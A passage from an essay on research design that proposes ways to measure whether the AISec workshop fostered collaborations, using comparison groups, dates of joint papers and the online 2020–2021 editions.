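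A researcher could compare the chairs' later work with that of people who had similar publication records but never organized AISec. People who turned down an invitation to be a chair would be an even better comparison group, since the organizers had thought them equally suitable, but there may be too few of them to study statistically.

The dates of joint papers are useful but imperfect evidence of where a collaboration began. Oprea's team presented its work on poisoned regression at AISec in November 2017, when Biggio was one of the editors of the proceedings. In May 2018 several members of that team and Biggio published a paper together at IEEE S&P. They had probably started working together before they could have met at the workshop in Dallas, even though the order of events suggests that the collaboration began there, because writing a paper and getting it through review usually takes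 many months. Early drafts, emails or interviews could show when the work began and how the authors had met.

The two online editions, in 2020 and 2021, allow another test. If talking in person leads to new collaborations, people who first took part in those years should have formed fewer than people who first took part in 2019 or 2022. The pandemic disrupted research everywhere, so the study would also need to measure the change among similar researchers who did not attend AISec from 2019 to 2022. A larger drop among AISec's participants would suggest that meeting in person at the workshop helped people form collaborations.
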